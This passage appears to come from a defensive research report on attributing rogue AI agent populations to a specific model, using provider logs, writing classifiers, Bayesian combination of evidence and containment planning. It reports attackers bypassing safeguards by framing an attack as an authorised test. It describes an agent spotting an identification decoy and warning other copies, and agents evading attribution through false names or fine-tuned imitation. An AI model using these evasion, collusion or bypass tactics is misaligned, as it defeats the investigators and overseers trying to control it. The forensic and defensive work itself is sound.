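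The developer can learn more by searching its request logs for text that victims recorded. The text has to be distinctive, such as a long phishing message, because a command like `ls` would match many legitimate requests. If the developer finds the message in a response its service sent shortly before the victim received it, the agent almost certainly used the service.

If the developer finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that the weights were stolen and a 90% chance that the agents used the service. If a search would find 95% of true matches, an empty result raises the probability of theft to 69%:

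P(stolen | no match) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69

If the search would find only 60% of true matches, the probability rises to just 22%. The search may also need to cover partner companies that host the model. The RubyGems case suggests that the search may be less thorough than the developer believes.

The date a model version was retired could be another clue. If the developer stopped offering the version everywhere in March and agents were still running on it in April, the agents must have had a copy of the weights. Investigators would first have to rule out that the agents had switched to a similar model.

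#### A provider's service or a developer's own machines

If the agents use a provider's service, the provider's logs can show which account sent each request, when, and which model version answered. Of the four origins, only this one has records that can identify the deployment directly. The provider can also close an account to stop every copy that depends on it, at least until the agents obtain another.

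These records are of little use if the provider won't search them. *Dark models*, an opinion article (Lee, 2026), describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight agents worked for four days and compromised at least 85 accounts. The security company Dream found that the attackers had got past the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised test, but it could not determine which model they had used. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products.

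Agents on a developer's own machines may not have a customer account to trace. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* notes that the AI itself, an insider, an outside hacker or some combination of these could start an unauthorised deployment. The developer might be able to identify the model from its logs but not who or what started the deployment. Outsiders need those logs even if they have connected the agents with the developer's computers, as Hugging Face did.

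### Combining evidence from many copies

If investigators have only the agents' writing, they can classify samples from many copies and compare the results. On one of the decoy services that Pasquini and colleagues tested, the classifier picked the right model out of 15 candidates 45% of the time from writing alone.

Suppose all 15 are equally likely beforehand and the classifier's errors are spread evenly. Each wrong model then has a 0.55/14, or 3.9%, chance of being named. If n independent verdicts all name model A, the probability that A is correct is

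P(A | n verdicts for A) = 0.45<sup>n</sup> / (0.45<sup>n</sup> + 14 × 0.039<sup>n</sup>)

This gives 45% for one verdict, about 90% for two and about 99% for three. A weak classifier can therefore provide strong evidence if enough independent samples point to the same model.

Verdicts on two agents running the same model would agree only about 22% of the time, so investigators will usually get mixed verdicts. With 20 copies of one model, they could expect about nine verdicts for the right model and fewer than one for each wrong model, so the right one would stand out.

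These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the 45% result runs from 35% to 55%, and across that range two agreeing verdicts give 80% to 95% confidence. Accuracy also varied greatly between models, and the errors were probably not spread evenly.

#### Copies that repeat one another

The calculation also assumes that each verdict rests on separate evidence. In one test by Pasquini and colleagues, an agent running Kimi-K3 wrote documents to obtain the keys for one site, then resubmitted them for a second site with only the site's name changed. Counting both sets would count the same evidence twice.

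Copies of a rogue agent could often repeat one another, because they may share files, instructions or prepared messages. If 1,000 copies send the same phishing message, investigators should count the messages as one sample. They should also collect samples from different tasks, since a shared task can bias the classifier towards the same wrong answer on every sample.

Agents could also spoil a decoy by sharing information. One agent recognised a planted instruction as an attempt to identify it, and included a warning in its final report for any other agents that reached the server. If the copies in a population exchanged such warnings, one copy's discovery could lead the rest to avoid the decoy or give false answers.

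#### Deciding which copies belong together

Before combining evidence, investigators need some reason to think the copies run the same model. A shared file or access key would help. If the agents hold conversations, investigators can also use White and colleagues' method for linking agents that share a model and instructions.

That method can work even on models it was not trained on. When White and colleagues trained their network on conversations with three models and tested it on three others, its AUC was 0.75, close to the 0.77 in their main test with one conversation per agent. Investigators should still look for other connections, because the method makes many false links.

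### When the errors all point the same way

The calculation can identify the wrong model if the population runs an unlisted relative of a suspect. Suppose it runs a private variant of model A, and the classifier attributes 45% of the variant's samples to A, the same rate as for A's own samples. Those attributions are all wrong, but each one will make investigators who assume their list of suspects is complete more confident that the population runs A.

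The table compares that mistaken confidence with the correct figure if investigators had allowed for the variant and considered it as likely as each listed model:

| Verdicts, all for A | A, assuming a complete list | A, allowing for the variant | A or the variant |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 62% |
| 2 | 90% | 47% | 95% |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |

More verdicts rule out the other models but cannot separate A from the variant, so the probability of A never rises above 50%. Investigators can still become very confident that the model is one of the two. If both belong to the same family, investigators have identified the family and should report only that.

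Sometimes they can't even report the family, because detectors can mistake one company's model for another's, as they do with Kimi K3 and Claude.

If collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help distinguish two models, a different kind of evidence may. Zhao and colleagues could do no better than guess when they tried to tell two related models apart by their first copying mistakes. Looking at how the models corrected those mistakes raised accuracy to 93% for the Llama pair and 97% for the Qwen pair.

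Both models in each pair were on the list, though. Investigators would need samples of an unlisted variant's writing, or a copy of its weights, to identify it. With a captured copy of the weights, they could find out in minutes that thousands of writing samples had pointed to the wrong version.

### Mixed populations and changes of model

Some copies may run a different model, perhaps because their machines are less powerful or they have stolen access to a different service. Suppose 70 of 100 copies run model A and 30 run model B. At the accuracy used above, investigators would expect about 33 verdicts for A, 16 for B and four for each of the other candidates. If they reported only the most common answer, they would miss the 30 copies running model B.

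However, a population running a single model can also give two common answers. Agents running GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes gave their name as GLM-5.3 at one of the decoys, so a population running only GLM-5.3-Flash could appear to contain both models. Investigators should check whether the two groups also differ in something independent of their answers, such as their files or network addresses. If some captured machines contain one set of weights and the rest contain another, the population is mixed.

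The agents may also change models over time. If they moved from A to B in June, combining evidence from May and July would produce the same two common answers as a mixed population. Sorting the samples by date would reveal the change, and responders could then see that some of their information about the agents' abilities was out of date.

If each agent uses one model to plan and another to write, collecting more messages will make investigators surer only of the writing model.

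### Deliberate imitation

An attacker who wants investigators to blame another model can easily tell agents to give a false name, but Pasquini and colleagues found that this barely changed the agents' writing. Fine-tuning can produce a more convincing imitation. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a weaker model could pass as a stronger one on several existing fingerprint tests and still do useful work.

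They studied companies that secretly sell access to a cheaper model, not rogue agents. But an attacker could use the same approach, and every copy of the altered model would have the same disguise. Combining verdicts from those copies would make investigators more confident in the wrong answer, as it would with an unlisted relative.

Zhang, Li and Wang argue mathematically that such a small adjustment cannot make a weaker model match a much stronger one on every question. Existing tests are vulnerable to this imitation because they use few questions and relatively simple classifiers. Investigators therefore have a better chance with varied, unpublished tests, and a better chance still with model weights or provider records, which don't depend on how the model writes.

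A false identification could do serious damage. In the RAND scenario, evidence that appeared to implicate China could have led officials to prepare for a confrontation when they needed China's cooperation. The harm would be especially great if rogue agents imitated another model and officials treated that model's developer, or the developer's home country, as the attacker.

### What responders can do with an answer

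Once responders know the model, they can alert its developer, who can look for signs of theft or misuse. If the agents use the developer's service, the developer can close their accounts and block similar requests. It can't cut off agents that run on an open-weight model, but it may have test results and reference samples that would help responders.

Responders can also run the model in a laboratory to estimate what the agents can do. They need to include the harness if they can recover it, because testing the model alone could badly underestimate the agents' abilities. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* found that a well-designed harness made up for much of the difference between smaller and larger models, for example by supplying details of an exploit when the model needed them.

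Defenders can use the same laboratory copy to improve detection. They can record how it behaves on their own systems, see which decoys work on it, and check whether their defences stop it. One set of experiments could help protect every network the population attacks, as long as the copies use similar harnesses.

Responders who know the model still have to locate the other copies and identify any operator. A matching hash shows what is running on the machine they examined, but they need network traffic, hosting records or reports from other victims to find the rest. Provider records may lead to an account, but its owner may be another victim whose access key the agents stole.

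### Whether to wait for an identification

Many containment measures work no matter which model is involved. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the intruder used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials before it knew which model was responsible. Participants in the RAND exercises also wanted "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

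If a population of 1,000 copies doubled every day, responders who waited three days would face 8,000. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend preparing rapid, flexible measures.

The argument for investing in identification is that some of the most effective measures depend on it. Closing one provider account might stop thousands of copies, while an early warning of theft could let a developer secure its other models. Neither is possible if responders don't know whom to contact. Participants in the RAND exercises doubted that the government could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly enough, and several suggested partnerships with AI companies.

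Much of this work has to happen before an emergency. Developers need to keep searchable logs and secure records of their models' hashes, and researchers need reference samples from new models and common variants. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that investigators have no standard way to obtain evidence from a provider. They recommend asking for it early, before the provider updates the model.

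Defenders also need tools that will process the evidence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with leading commercial models, the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

Responders should start containment immediately, while trying to identify the model. How certain they need to be about the model depends on what they plan to do with the answer. If a few analyses of the agents' writing point to the same model, that is enough to ask its developer to search its logs. Suspending a model for all its users would require much stronger evidence, such as matching request logs, because suspending the wrong one would disrupt all its customers and leave the rogue agents running.
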